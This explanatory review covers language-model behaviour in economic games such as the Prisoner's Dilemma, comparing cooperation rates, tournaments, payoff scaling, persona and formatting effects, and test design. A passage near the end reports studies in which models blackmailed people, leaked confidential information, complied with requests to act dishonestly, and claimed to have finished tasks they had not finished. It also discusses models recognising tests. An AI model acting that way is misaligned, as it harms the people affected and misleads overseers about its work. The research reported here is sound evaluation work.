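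Opus 4.6 played 72 trials of these games, an average of about seven per game. Its overall rate has a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 79%, but a rate based on seven trials with the same spread would have a margin of roughly 25 points either way. The data are therefore enough to show that Opus 4.6 cooperates much more than GPT-5 Nano on average, but not to show precisely whether it treats a public fund differently from a Prisoner's Dilemma.

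### Whether cooperators also trust more and demand less

In a standard trust game, one player sends some tokens to a partner, the experimenter triples them, and the partner decides how many to return. GPT-5 Nano, the least cooperative model, also had the lowest trust index, at 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.5, which cooperated 70.4% of the time, had the highest, at 0.66. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B was an exception to this pattern, cooperating only 19.9% of the time but with a trust index of 0.59, slightly above the average for Anthropic's models. It also cooperated more often after a partner defected (22.2%) than after a partner cooperated (14.3%), so a partner could have gained by exploiting it.

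Affonso reports no such link between cooperation and bargaining. In the Nash demand game, two players simultaneously demand shares of 100 tokens. If the demands total 100 or less, each player receives what they demanded. Otherwise, both receive nothing. Average demands in cross-play were between 32% and 51%, regardless of how often a model cooperated in other games. Affonso concludes from this that a model that cooperates 70% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma does not demand less in bargaining.

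The conclusion may be right, but the evidence for it is thin. Only the 16 cheaper models took part in cross-play, and none of them cooperated more than 57% of the time. The four models that cooperated about 70% of the time did not take part. Affonso also reports that Anthropic's models demanded 32% to 41% in this game and that OpenAI's newest models demanded more, which suggests that cooperative models may ask for less after all. A published correlation between models' cooperation rates and their demands would help to settle the question.

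The categories also overlap. One of the ten cooperation games lets each player take up to 50 units from a shared resource. Players keep what they take, but everyone gets nothing if the total passes 70. This is nearly the same problem as the Nash demand game, which Affonso counts as negotiation. A model that takes a modest share would look cooperative in the first category but weak at negotiating in the second. Low demands don't always help, either, since two players who each demand 40 tokens in the Nash game leave 20 unclaimed.

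In a broader analysis, Affonso applied principal component analysis to all the games at once. This method finds combinations of measures that account for as much as possible of the variation between models. The largest component accounted for 24.8% of the variation and the next for 10.1%. With 25 models there can be at most 24 components, which average about 4% each, so behaviour in different games was clearly related. But a single trait that governed behaviour everywhere would have accounted for far more than a quarter of the variation. The remaining components account for about 65%, and the analysis cannot separate real differences between games from noise.

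### The same product line, a different player

Cooperation rates often changed sharply when a developer released a new version of a model.

| Product line | Cooperation rate, from older to newer versions |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Mini | GPT-4o Mini 50.3%, GPT-4.1 Mini 38.5%, GPT-5 Mini 6.3% |
| OpenAI, Nano | GPT-4.1 Nano 15.1%, GPT-5 Nano 1.5% |
| OpenAI, full size | GPT-4.1 53.7%, GPT-5.3 23.0%, GPT-5.4 48.4% |
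| Google, Flash | Gemini 2.0 8.3%, Gemini 2.5 28.5%, Gemini 3 56.8% |
| Google, Pro | Gemini 3 56.2%, Gemini 3.1 35.7% |
| Anthropic, Sonnet | Claude 4.5 69.0%, Claude 4.6 70.9% |
| Anthropic, Opus | Claude 4.5 70.4%, Claude 4.6 71.5% |

Individual model lines are less consistent than Affonso's summary of a fall at OpenAI and a rise at Google. OpenAI's full-size models recovered most of their earlier losses between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, and Google's Pro line fell by 20 points in one release. The headline fall at OpenAI, from 50.3% to 1.5%, also compares a Mini model with a smaller Nano model, so it reflects a change in size as well as generation.

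The defection rate rose from 49.7% for GPT-4o Mini to 93.7% for GPT-5 Mini, slightly less than double, while the cooperation rate fell to an eighth of its earlier value. Affonso mistakenly warns that a company switching from the older model to the newer one would get a model that defects 33 times more often. The practical warning still holds, because the newer model rarely cooperates.

A model's developer predicts its cooperation rate less well than Affonso suggests. Affonso calls the developer the strongest predictor of cooperation, but only about 40% of the variation in the published rates is between developers, and the other 60% is between models from the same developer. The developer is a good guide for Anthropic's larger models, whose rates all lie within 2.5 points of each other, but a poor one for OpenAI's, whose rates range from 1.5% to 53.7%.

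### What happens in the last round

Every prompt in Affonso's study stated how many rounds the game would last, which gave a selfish player a reason to defect in round 10. Models that had cooperated at similar rates in round 9 cooperated at different rates in round 10.

| Model | Cooperation in round 9 | Cooperation in round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.9% | 32.2% |
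| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.1% | 1.5% |

Human players typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the final round. Over the first nine rounds, Opus 4.6 cooperated about 73% of the time on average and Gemini 3 Pro about 62%, so a tester who stopped there would have missed the much larger difference between the two models in the final round.

Affonso suggests that models like Opus 4.6 treat cooperation as valuable in itself, whereas the Gemini 3 models cooperate only while a partner can punish them. The models' written reasoning fits this interpretation, since Gemini's vocabulary shifts in round 10 from "trust" and "reputation" to "defect". But Affonso concedes that the Claude models may not have applied the argument for defecting in the last round. Opus 4.6 may also have kept to its usual habit of returning cooperation, which would have produced its 56.9% cooperation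 rate in round 10 if about 59% of its partners had cooperated in round 9. Testers could ask the model what a selfish player should do in round 10. If it answered correctly and still cooperated, ignorance of the argument would not explain its choice.

The difference matters most when dealings have a known end, such as the final delivery under a contract. In a business relationship with no fixed end, the two kinds of model could be hard to tell apart for years.

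### When models write whole strategies

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) tested four newer models in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma using a different method, taken from *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis and colleagues, 2025). Each model wrote 75 complete strategies in English (25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral) and then turned them into computer programs, instead of choosing moves one at a time. The programs played each other in matches of 1,000 rounds, and the results were used in a simulation of evolution.

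The simulation started with twelve agents, four with each of three attitudes. Agents that scored well were more likely to be copied in place of others, and the process ran until only one attitude was left. If the attitudes were equally successful, each would take over in a third of the runs. With strategies written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, the aggressive attitude took over in 2% of 500 runs, compared with 4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the original study. With strategies written by GPT-5.4 Mini, it took over in 2%, compared with 14% for the older ChatGPT-4o.

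Anthropic's models look stable across versions here, as they do in Affonso's data. OpenAI's small model, GPT-5.4 Mini, is the most cooperative of the four, whereas the small GPT-5 models were the least cooperative in Affonso's study. These results are compatible because Affonso didn't test GPT-5.4 Mini and the two methods measure different things. Zúñiga Bolívar told the models which attitude to adopt, so the simulation shows which kind of strategy succeeds, not which kind the model would choose.

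Aggressive strategies can die out simply because a model is bad at writing them. GPT-5.4 Mini's almost never cooperated, even with partners that would have rewarded cooperation, and they earned only 45% as much as its cooperative strategies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked much less safe when it criticised and rewrote its own work. Its aggressive strategies then earned 91% as much as its cooperative ones, up from 61%, and took over in 23% of runs, up from 2%.

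The contest between "cooperative" and "neutral" strategies is less informative. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, both kinds cooperated with each other about 99% of the time, and each took over in 49% of runs. Zúñiga Bolívar reports that cooperative strategies won most often for ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt, but that count depends partly on how near-identical strategies divided the wins. The stronger result is that aggressive strategies took over less often than expected by chance for all twelve. This held only when moves were carried out reliably; when the simulation reversed 10% of moves at random, aggressive strategies did better for every combination.

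Developers rank differently again under other methods. Zúñiga Bolívar cites an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes with older models and a game about donations, in which Claude was the most cooperative, followed by Gemini and then GPT. Such comparisons differ in model, game and method all at once, so a claim like "this developer's models cooperate" needs to specify all three.

### SocialGym's tournament

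SocialGym tests a wider range of social situations. Its 22 games include the Prisoner's Dilemma and bargaining. They also include Werewolves, where players must work out who secretly belongs to the opposing team, and Survivor, where they form alliances and vote each other out. The rules of each game determine the result, so no language model has to judge the conversation. The ten models played 4,588 episodes, and every model faced the others in every role.

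GPT-5-mini ranked first in overall Elo, which covers 18 of the games, and Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model, ranked last. But Qwen3-1.7B ranked first in three games, and SocialGym's records suggest that social skill contributed little to those results.

- In Insider, players ask yes-or-no questions to find a secret word, then vote on which of them knew it all along. Qwen3-1.7B's questions were so poor that the Insider usually had to name the word, which gave the Insider away. Its players caught the Insider in 76% of the games in which someone found the word, compared with 26% for GPT-5-mini's, who found the word together and so learned nothing about who had known it.
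- In Sheriff of Nottingham, merchants may smuggle goods and bribe an inspector. Qwen3-1.7B smuggled in only 2% of bags and inspected 84% of those that came with a bribe. This happened to suit a game in which most bribes hid contraband.
- In the Minority Game, players try to pick the less popular option. If everyone else picks at random, no strategy does better than random choice, so the game leaves little room for skill.

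Rankings also changed with the side a model played. In Resistance, hidden spies try to sabotage a team's missions. GPT-5-mini was rated 1296 when it played for the Resistance and 1076 as a spy, while Qwen2.5-3B was rated 603 for the Resistance and 1050 as a spy. The two sides win about equally often when all players move at random, so the differences come from the models rather than the rules. Across all six hidden-role games, the median gap between a model's two ratings was 190 points, nearly as large as the 200-point gap between the first and last models in the overall ranking.

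Like other ratings based on wins and losses, these can penalise a player for accepting a deal that benefits both sides. In Bargaining, two players divide ten tokens, and both get nothing if the responder rejects the offer. GPT-5-mini accepted 81% of offers that gave it less than half and won 56% of its games, while GPT-4o accepted only 22% of such offers and won 76%.

The four games that SocialGym reports separately as cooperative have the same problem. If all the players in its Stag Hunt catch the stag, they tie and nobody wins. Two models had a win rate of 0% in that game, which could mean they always hunted stag.

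### Three reasons why rankings disagree

SocialGym measures agreement between rankings with Spearman's rank correlation. The correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. A low value between two games can mean that the results are noisy, that the games require different skills, or that the models have a relevant skill but use it in only one of the games.

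To account for noise, He and colleagues randomly split each family's episodes into two halves and ranked the models on each half. The agreement between the two rankings shows how reliable the family's ranking is. If a family's ranking were just the overall ranking plus noise, its correlation with the overall ranking should be close to the square root of that reliability. The economic games, for example, had a reliability of 0.68, so noise alone would lower the correlation to about 0.82.

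| Family of games | Correlation with overall ranking | Correlation expected if only noise differed |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden roles, such as Werewolves | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Social strategy, such as Survivor | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Small repeated games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| Bluffing, such as Liar's Dice | 0.47 | 0.95 |
| Economic, such as Bargaining | 0.04 | 0.82 |

Noise cannot explain the last three rows. The models rank differently in hidden-role games than they do in bargaining or the Prisoner's Dilemma. The figure for hidden-role games is high partly because they supplied 43% of the episodes, but weighting the five families equally produced almost the same overall ranking. The economic figure is based on only two games.

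A reliable difference between models is not necessarily a difference in skill. In the small repeated games, the median model was only 10 Elo points better than a player that moved at random, and two models were clearly worse than that player. Yet the models ranked in nearly the same order in both halves of the data. Stable habits can produce that pattern. For example, a model that tends to repeat its last move in Rock-Paper-Scissors will lose in both halves to any opponent that notices.

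A model may do better in one game than another because the games need different skills, or because it fails to transfer a skill they share. To tell which, researchers have to follow the same skill from one game to another. SocialGym's data let them do this for the skill of spotting hidden opponents. GPT-5-mini voted for a hidden opponent 77% of the time in Werewolves, 82% in Chameleon and 99% in Undercover, all far above chance. In Insider it did so 27% of the time, when random votes would give 25%. But the players in Insider had found the word together and had almost no evidence to go on, so the low score doesn't show that the skill failed to transfer.

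Keeping secrets is a better example of a skill that did not carry over, even from one part of a game to another. In Chameleon, every player except one, the Chameleon, knows a secret word. Each player gives a clue to show that they know it, and then the players discuss who the Chameleon might be. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o never gave the word itself as a clue, but they named it when they discussed their suspicions in 70% and 96% of their games, respectively. In one game, GPT-5-mini's players gave clues such as "scrum" and "tackle", and one of them then explained that the clues pointed to rugby. A Chameleon that had been caught could still guess the word, and guessed correctly in 63% of games where a player had named it, compared with 15% where nobody had. The instructions may be partly responsible, because they did not explicitly warn players that the Chameleon could read the discussion.

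An experiment with conversation helps explain why results from the hidden-role games agree. When He and colleagues removed the discussion from Werewolves, GPT-5-mini's villagers won 30% of their games instead of 96%, and the range of the models' ratings shrank from 725 points to 232. Giving each player time to reason privately did not restore the advantage. These games seem to share the use of conversation to pass on evidence and persuade others, whereas SocialGym's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma allows no conversation.

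### Correlations with other benchmarks

SocialGym also compared its rankings with results on existing tests. The overall ranking had a correlation of 0.79 with MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and 0.89 with ToMBench, which tests whether a model can tell what characters in a story know and believe. For the small repeated games, the correlations were 0.56 with MMLU-Pro and 0.38 with ToMBench. For the economic games, both were close to zero.

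Models' overall ranking correlated only weakly with their scores on two tests of whether a model knows when to keep information private (0.17 and 0.28). Models that kept the location secret in Spyfall, however, tended to do well on one of those tests (a correlation of 0.65) and on FANToM, which tests reasoning about beliefs (0.91).

Affonso argues that capability tests cannot show how cooperative a model is. SocialGym's figures partly support this, because general tests predicted success well in hidden-role games but hardly at all in bargaining. But those figures measure winning rather than cooperating, and they cover only ten models. With ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so many of the lower correlations are compatible with either no relationship or a moderate one.

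SocialGym's tournament included none of the strongest models of 2026. Its best player was GPT-5-mini, and seven of its ten models had 32 billion parameters or fewer. Affonso's study includes larger models, but none newer than GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which now have successors. *How Behavioral Structure Shapes Agent Strategy in Language-Based Economic Games* used only one model, the later Claude Sonnet 5, so it cannot show whether newer models still differ so widely.

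### From games to work done for people

Researchers who let language models play economic games have to ask what the results are evidence of, a question that *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) traces to Horton's 2023 simulations. To test directly whether games predict how an agent will behave when it buys or negotiates for somebody, researchers could run the same models in both settings and compare the rankings. Neither Affonso nor SocialGym's designers did this. Affonso cites Magentic Marketplace, Microsoft's simulated market in which agents act for both buyers and sellers, as a sign of where such agents are heading, but does not compare cooperation rates in games with results from that market.

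Affonso draws on a shopping experiment by Allouah and colleagues in which the choice of model changed what an agent bought. Agents running Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness tracker in 45% of their purchases, while agents running GPT-5.1 chose it in 6%. This supports the warning that replacing a model can change an agent's conduct, but it does not link that conduct to behavior in games, since neither model was among Affonso's 25 models and choosing a tracker involves no temptation to defect.

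The two settings also differ in the instructions agents receive. The models in Affonso's games did not act on anyone's behalf, and Affonso planned versions with stated goals and personalities but did not run them at scale. An agent at work is told to get the lowest price or to protect a client. Köbis and colleagues, whose study Affonso cites, found that language-model agents complied with requests to act dishonestly 79% to 98% of the time, compared with 42% for people. If agents follow such requests this readily, the user's instructions may matter more than how the model behaves without them.

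Good test results have sometimes failed to predict how models behave in more realistic settings. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment by Lynch and colleagues, who gave models access to email in a fictional company and then put them under pressure, for example by having the company change direction. Models from every developer sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked confidential information, though they did well on ordinary safety tests. Shapira and colleagues let agents with lasting memories use email and other tools for two weeks while twenty researchers interacted with them. Some agents revealed confidential information to strangers, and some reported finishing tasks they had not finished.

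These cases show that a model can answer well on a test and still behave badly, but the tests were not games. A ten-round game records what a model does when cooperating lowers its own payoff, and it might predict behavior better than a questionnaire does, though none of these studies tested that.

### Recognising the game

A model may behave differently in a game because it recognises the problem or recognises that it is being tested. Neutral names such as "J" and "F" do little to hide a game as well documented as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Per thousand words of reasoning, GPT-5 Nano used "equilibrium" 2.7 times and "fairness" 0.2 times, while Claude Opus 4.6 used them 0.9 and 4.7 times. GPT-5 Nano may have been giving the textbook answer to a familiar problem, in which case its 1.5% is weak evidence of how it would treat a supplier.

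Zúñiga Bolívar's study indirectly tests whether models behave better in a game they recognise. The models also wrote strategies for disguised versions of the game, such as a trade negotiation described without any game theory. Aggressive strategies did better in the disguised versions for all four models. With Gemini 2.5 Flash they took over in 24% of runs instead of 2%, and with GPT-5.4 Mini in 12% instead of 2%. This is what one would expect if recognising the game improves behaviour, but the disguise also changed the story, and the models had to translate their strategies back into the original game. Either change could have altered the results.

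It is harder to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested than whether it recognises the game. Affonso counted 24 terms in the models' reasoning, including "Nash", "trust" and "retaliation", but none that would reveal a suspicion of being tested. The study's 545,691 passages of reasoning are public, so other researchers could search them for remarks about being tested and compare cooperation rates in passages with and without such remarks. The search would still miss cases where a model suspected a test but didn't write it down.

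## When wording matters more than payoffs

A language-model agent can make the right move in a game without using the payoffs. A model's training text contains many stories about firms that undercut each other and friends who share, and many textbook answers to the Prisoner's Dilemma. If a new situation resembles one of these, the model may produce the move that usually goes with it. This shortcut works only when the wording suggests the move that the payoffs favor. If testers make the two conflict in a new game, an agent that did well on familiar games can do badly, even though the rules are just as simple.

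### One story, two payoff tables

*Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (Lorè and Heydari, 2023) built all its games from the same four payoffs (10, 5, 3 and 2). Its Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt differ only in which outcomes earn the 10 and the 5.

| A player's payoff for | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperating with a cooperator | 5 | 10 |
| Defecting against a cooperator | 10 | 5 |
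| Defecting against a defector | 3 | 3 |
| Cooperating with a defector | 2 | 2 |

Suppose the same story introduces both payoff tables, with the heads of two firms meeting once to discuss a deal. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns more whatever the partner does. In the Stag Hunt, if the partner cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating earns 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) on average and defecting earns 5*p* + 3(1 − *p*), so cooperating is better whenever *p* is above 1/6. Two agents that defect in both games because firms are rivals will get 3 each in the Stag Hunt, instead of the 10 each they would get by cooperating.

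Suppose each payoff table also comes with a second story, in which the players are friends. An agent that relies only on the story defects when the players are firms and cooperates when they are friends, whatever the payoffs.

| | Two firms | Two friends |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Payoffs: defect. Story: defect | Payoffs: defect. Story: cooperate |
| Stag Hunt | Payoffs: cooperate. Story: defect | Payoffs: cooperate. Story: cooperate |

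Testers who ran only the Prisoner's Dilemma between firms and the Stag Hunt between friends could not tell this agent from one that follows the payoffs.

### Firms and friends in 2023

Lorè and Heydari combined four games with five stories and ran each of the 20 combinations 300 times on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2. The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt, Chicken and the "Prisoner's Delight", in which cooperating is best whatever the partner does. The stories included a summit between heads of state, a meeting between chief executives and a chat between friends.

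GPT-3.5 responded more to the story than to the game, and often defected even in the Prisoner's Delight. Asked to explain one such choice, it wrote that 2 points were more than 3. GPT-4 responded mainly to the payoffs. In most stories it tended to cooperate in the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Delight and to defect in the other two games. But when the story was about friends, it cooperated almost regardless of the game. LLaMa-2 was more sensitive than GPT-4 to the story but distinguished better between the four games.

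GPT-4 seemed to sort the games by whether exploiting a cooperator gave a higher payoff than cooperating with one. That rule gives the right answer in the Prisoner's Dilemma but doesn't distinguish it from Chicken, where the best reply to a defector is to cooperate. GPT-4 also called a Stag Hunt "a classic example of the prisoner's dilemma" but then cooperated, so the name a model gives a game is weak evidence of what determines its move.

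The friends result is hard to interpret because the two stories may have changed what the players wanted as well as who they were. If so, different moves would be reasonable. When GPT-4 explained why it cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma with a friend, it gave maintaining the friendship as an aim that both players shared. In the business story, it described both players as trying to maximise profit.

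### Multiplying every payoff

Changing the units avoids this ambiguity. Multiplying every payoff by 10 or by 0.01 doesn't change which move has the higher expected payoff, so an agent that chooses only by expected payoff should behave the same way.

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested this on five commercial models. Each model played a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself, with penalties to minimise instead of points to collect. The researchers multiplied the penalties by one of ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000, and wrote the prompts in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. They also told each player either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". The models made 200,000 decisions in total.

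The last two columns below show how many percentage points more often a model cooperated as a "cooperative" player than as a "selfish" one.

| Model | Lowest and highest cooperation rate across the ten scales | Effect of "cooperative", no penalty above 1 | Effect of "cooperative", larger penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% and 45% | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% and 68% | −14 | +2 |
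| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% and 87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% and 49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% and 91% | −44 | −30 |

Every model's cooperation rate changed with the payoff scale by more than chance would explain. Most of the large changes came at small scales, where penalties were fractions. Because the models often moved in opposite directions, the average across all five varied by only 15 points, while Grok's rate varied by 64.

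Grok and GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated more as the stakes rose. Some sensitivity to scale could be rational, but an agent that also placed a fixed value on loyalty to its partner would cooperate less as the stakes rose. If loyalty were worth 3 penalty points to it at any scale, it would cooperate when betraying a cooperator saves only 0.02 points and defect when betrayal saves 2,000.

The effects of the personas suggest another explanation, which is that the models may have mistaken the penalties for rewards. Players who both chose Option A received a penalty of 6 each, and players who both chose Option B received 2 each. If they chose differently, the one who chose A received 0 and the other received 10. Option B is therefore the cooperative move. If a model read the penalties as rewards, the game would still be a Prisoner's Dilemma, but A would be the cooperative move and B the selfish one. A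 "selfish" player would then choose B, which would count as cooperation. Qwen3 and Grok behaved this way at every scale, and all five models did so when the penalties were smallest.

The Arabic and Chinese prompts encouraged this mistake, because they listed penalties but told the player to maximise a reward. For the same reason, the differences between languages may reflect the instructions instead of the language. Han and colleagues checked that their program scored the moves correctly, but note that this does not show whether the models understood the dilemma. They list other possible causes, including how models process small decimals and differences in how developers train them. Whatever the cause, a cooperation rate measured at one scale may not hold at another.

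### Roles that override the payoffs

Designers often give an agent a role, such as a buyer or a regulator. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026) tests whether agents with roles still respond to payoffs. Four agents played an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen. Each chose between a greener and a less green action, such as clean or polluting production.

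The four green actions formed a Nash equilibrium in 41 scenarios, meaning each was a best reply to the other three, and the four less green actions formed one in 12. The researchers varied whether they described each role's motives and whether they showed the full payoff table or only told the story. They used four small open models.

When the agents had role descriptions, they acted like an activist or a responsible government rather than playing strategically. This behavior happened to match the payoffs in the scenarios with a green equilibrium, and the agents reached it in most of them. They almost never reached the equilibrium in the other 12 scenarios, even though they were shown every payoff.

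Manoranjan and Gaikwad conclude that only agents using the two Qwen models follow the payoffs, and only when designers remove the role descriptions and show the payoff table. The results for that condition support a weaker conclusion.

| Model, with payoffs shown and no role description | Equilibrium reached, green scenarios | Equilibrium reached, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | 65% |
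| Qwen2.5-32B | 17% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 50% | 0% |

No model scored high in both columns, as an agent that followed the payoffs would. Qwen2.5-32B seems to have replaced one habit with another, since it missed the green equilibrium in five of six runs. Qwen2.5-7B comes closest to using the payoffs, since four random choices would reach the equilibrium only 6% of the time.

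The measure is also strict, because all four agents have to choose correctly. If three follow the payoffs and the activist always campaigns, the recorded rate is 0%. Agents without a description also kept their role names, and "Environmental Activist" suggests what to do.

### The same persona in prose and in bullet points

A prompt's layout can affect agents' behaviour more than roles and stories do, even though layout should carry almost no meaning. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (May 2026), Ye, Cao and colleagues gave agents in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma the same persona as a paragraph, a bullet list or a table. The persona told the agent to maximise its long-term payoff, look for patterns to exploit and stay competitive. The researchers published a fuller analysis in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (October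 2026).

With the paragraph, two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time, compared with 23.0% with the bullet list. Each figure comes from 30 games, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference is 62 to 88 percentage points. The largest difference between any two formats was 77.7 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

The texts differ slightly in meaning, since the paragraph mentions staying competitive in a closing phrase while the list gives it its own line. Still, few designers would expect such an edit to turn near-total cooperation into frequent defection.

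Part of the effect came from the agents responding to each other. Changing the paragraph to a list shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by 75 points when it played a copy of itself, but by an average of 27 points when it played four simple programs, such as tit-for-tat and constant defection. If the list makes both copies slightly more likely to defect early, each may retaliate against the other for the rest of the game. Interaction also increased the effect for Claude and Gemini but reduced it for DeepSeek.

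Ye and colleagues also described the game in three ways, which mattered less. Cooperation differed between descriptions by at most 19.3 points for GPT-5.2 and by under 10 for the other models. The first description used the name "Prisoner's Dilemma", the second offered a choice between cooperating "fairly" and "exploiting" the other player, and the third used the language of risk. Because only the first included the game's name, a difference between the first two could come from the name or from the moral language. The third was misleading because cooperation was labeled "safer", although a cooperator can end up with 0 and a defector always gets at least 1. Changing how the prompt presented earlier rounds, as a table or in sentences and with or without summary statistics, clearly affected only GPT-5.2, by 6.2 points.

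### Reasoning or remembering?

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, argue that models reason about the game, although the earlier results might suggest that they only match new situations to remembered ones. The researchers ran seven tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which language models played each other and classic strategies such as tit-for-tat. They varied the chance that a match would end after each round, and successful players gained copies in the next phase. The models made nearly 32,000 decisions and explained each one.

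| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% |

With these payoffs, steady cooperation is the best reply to tit-for-tat only if the chance of another round is above 2/3. That chance is 90%, 75% and 25% in the three rows, so Gemini's change of behaviour fits the theory. GPT-4o mini's behaviour changed in the opposite direction, and it died out in the last of these tournaments.

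Gemini's results rule out a single stored answer, such as "always play tit-for-tat" or "always defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma", but Gemini could still be applying a stored rule that short games favour defection. This rule is one of the best-known lessons about the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Payne and Alloui-Cros used the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 throughout. A model can apply it without comparing any payoffs, as long as it recognises that a 75% chance of ending makes a game short.

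Changing the payoffs would distinguish a model that relies on the rule from one that works out the payoffs against tit-for-tat. Suppose the payoff for mutual cooperation were 4.5 instead of 3. Even with a 75% chance of the game ending after each round, steady cooperation with tit-for-tat would earn 4.5/0.75 = 6 on average, while constant defection or alternation would earn about 5.3. The first model would defect, and the second would cooperate.

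Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) made this kind of change to Rock-Paper-Scissors in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*. In their version, rock beats scissors by 4 to 0, while the other two wins pay 3 to 1. The usual advice to play each move a third of the time no longer holds, because an opponent can exploit it by playing rock. The equilibrium is to play paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each.

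Unfamiliar opponents can also reveal a reliance on familiar patterns. Zheng and colleagues had six models play the game against two simple programs with fixed rules. The first program repeated a winning move and, after losing, switched to the move that beats its last one. On average, the models won 4.5 more rounds than this program did. The second program repeated a losing move and, after winning, switched to the move that its last one beats. People won 6.4 more rounds than this program did, but the models won 6.4 fewer. The first program's rule is close to the common human habit of repeating wins and changing after losses, which may have made it easier for the models to exploit. The study does not test this explanation, however, and all six models are now old.

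The written explanations are weaker evidence of reasoning than they appear. In one example that Payne and Alloui-Cros published, Gemini's explanation for defecting was partly that its opponent "seems likely to defect". The opponent was a forgiving version of tit-for-tat, which defects only after the other player has done so. Gemini had misinterpreted retaliation for its own defections as hostility. The explanation refers to the actual history, so it is more than a recited answer, but it is wrong about why the opponent defected.

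In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Das and Dube (2026) had a small open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, play 250 games of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against five simple strategies, without naming the game or the strategy. They cut off the model's written reasoning after each sentence and added a multiple-choice question about the opponent's strategy or the next move. They then read the probability of each answer from the model's final layer, before it wrote an answer. This gave them a sentence-by-sentence estimate of how the model classified its opponent and which move it was likely to choose.

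For all five opponents, the model's estimate of its opponent tended to change before its favoured move did. The estimate typically settled 29% of the way through the reasoning against a constant defector and 88% of the way through against tit-for-tat. The favoured move settled only near the end. Removing single sentences, such as one noting that the opponent had nearly always cooperated, changed the model's later predictions. These results are hard to reconcile with the model recalling a move as soon as it recognises the game.

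The model tended to defect when unsure, which suggests that it still relied on a stored habit. This helped against a random player, where defecting is the best move. The model gave the right strategy a probability of only 26%, but the best move a probability of 87%. The habit hurt it against tit-for-tat, because after a run of mutual defection it often mistook tit-for-tat for a player that always defects and kept defecting. In 94.6% of the cases where its reasoning about tit-for-tat ended in the wrong answer, it had reached the right answer earlier. Some of these mistakes were unavoidable, because the model saw only the last ten rounds, in which different strategies can look the same.

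A model can therefore work out who its opponent is and still fall back on a familiar move, and the mix of reasoning and memory seems to differ between models.

### When the wording carries information

An agent that ignored the story completely would often play worse. In a Stag Hunt, the best move depends on how likely the partner is to cooperate, and a friend is usually more likely to cooperate than a stranger. A story about a long-standing supplier also implies that today's choice will have consequences later. People respond to such cues too. Lorè and Heydari cite research in which people chose differently depending on whether researchers presented a game as a Wall Street venture or a community one.

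Ye and colleagues therefore distinguish changes that are relevant to a claim from changes that are not. If a relevant change alters the result, the claim holds only under some conditions, whereas if an irrelevant change does, the result depends on how the researchers built the test. Using bullet points is irrelevant to almost any claim about cooperation. Mentioning friendship is relevant unless the researchers have already fixed everything it could tell the agent about what each player wants, how likely the partner is to cooperate and whether they will meet again.

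It is harder to tell whether an agent is making a mistake when it has been given a role. A company that tells an agent to represent an environmental charity may want it to campaign even when staying quiet has the higher payoff. Campaigning is a mistake only if the payoffs include everything the charity cares about and the agent was told to maximise them.

### Controls that separate wording from incentives

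Testers can find out what an agent responds to by changing one feature of a game at a time.

| Control | What testers change | What an agent that follows the payoffs should do |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral labels | The names of the game and its moves | Make the same choice |
| Shuffled options | The order in which the moves appear | Make the same choice |
| Paraphrases | The wording and layout | Make the same choice |
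| Rescaled payoffs | The units | Make the same choice |
| Changed payoffs | Which move is best | Change its choice |

The last control is essential because an agent that always defects passes the other four perfectly. Neutral labels, such as the "J" and "F" in Affonso's games, are not enough either, because a model can still recognise the pattern of payoffs.

Shuffling the options matters because a model may favour whichever comes first. Suppose an agent picks the first of two options 70% of the time, regardless of the payoffs. It will seem to cooperate 70% of the time if cooperation comes first and 30% if it comes second. All three game descriptions that Ye and colleagues used list cooperation first, and Han and colleagues made defection Option A throughout.

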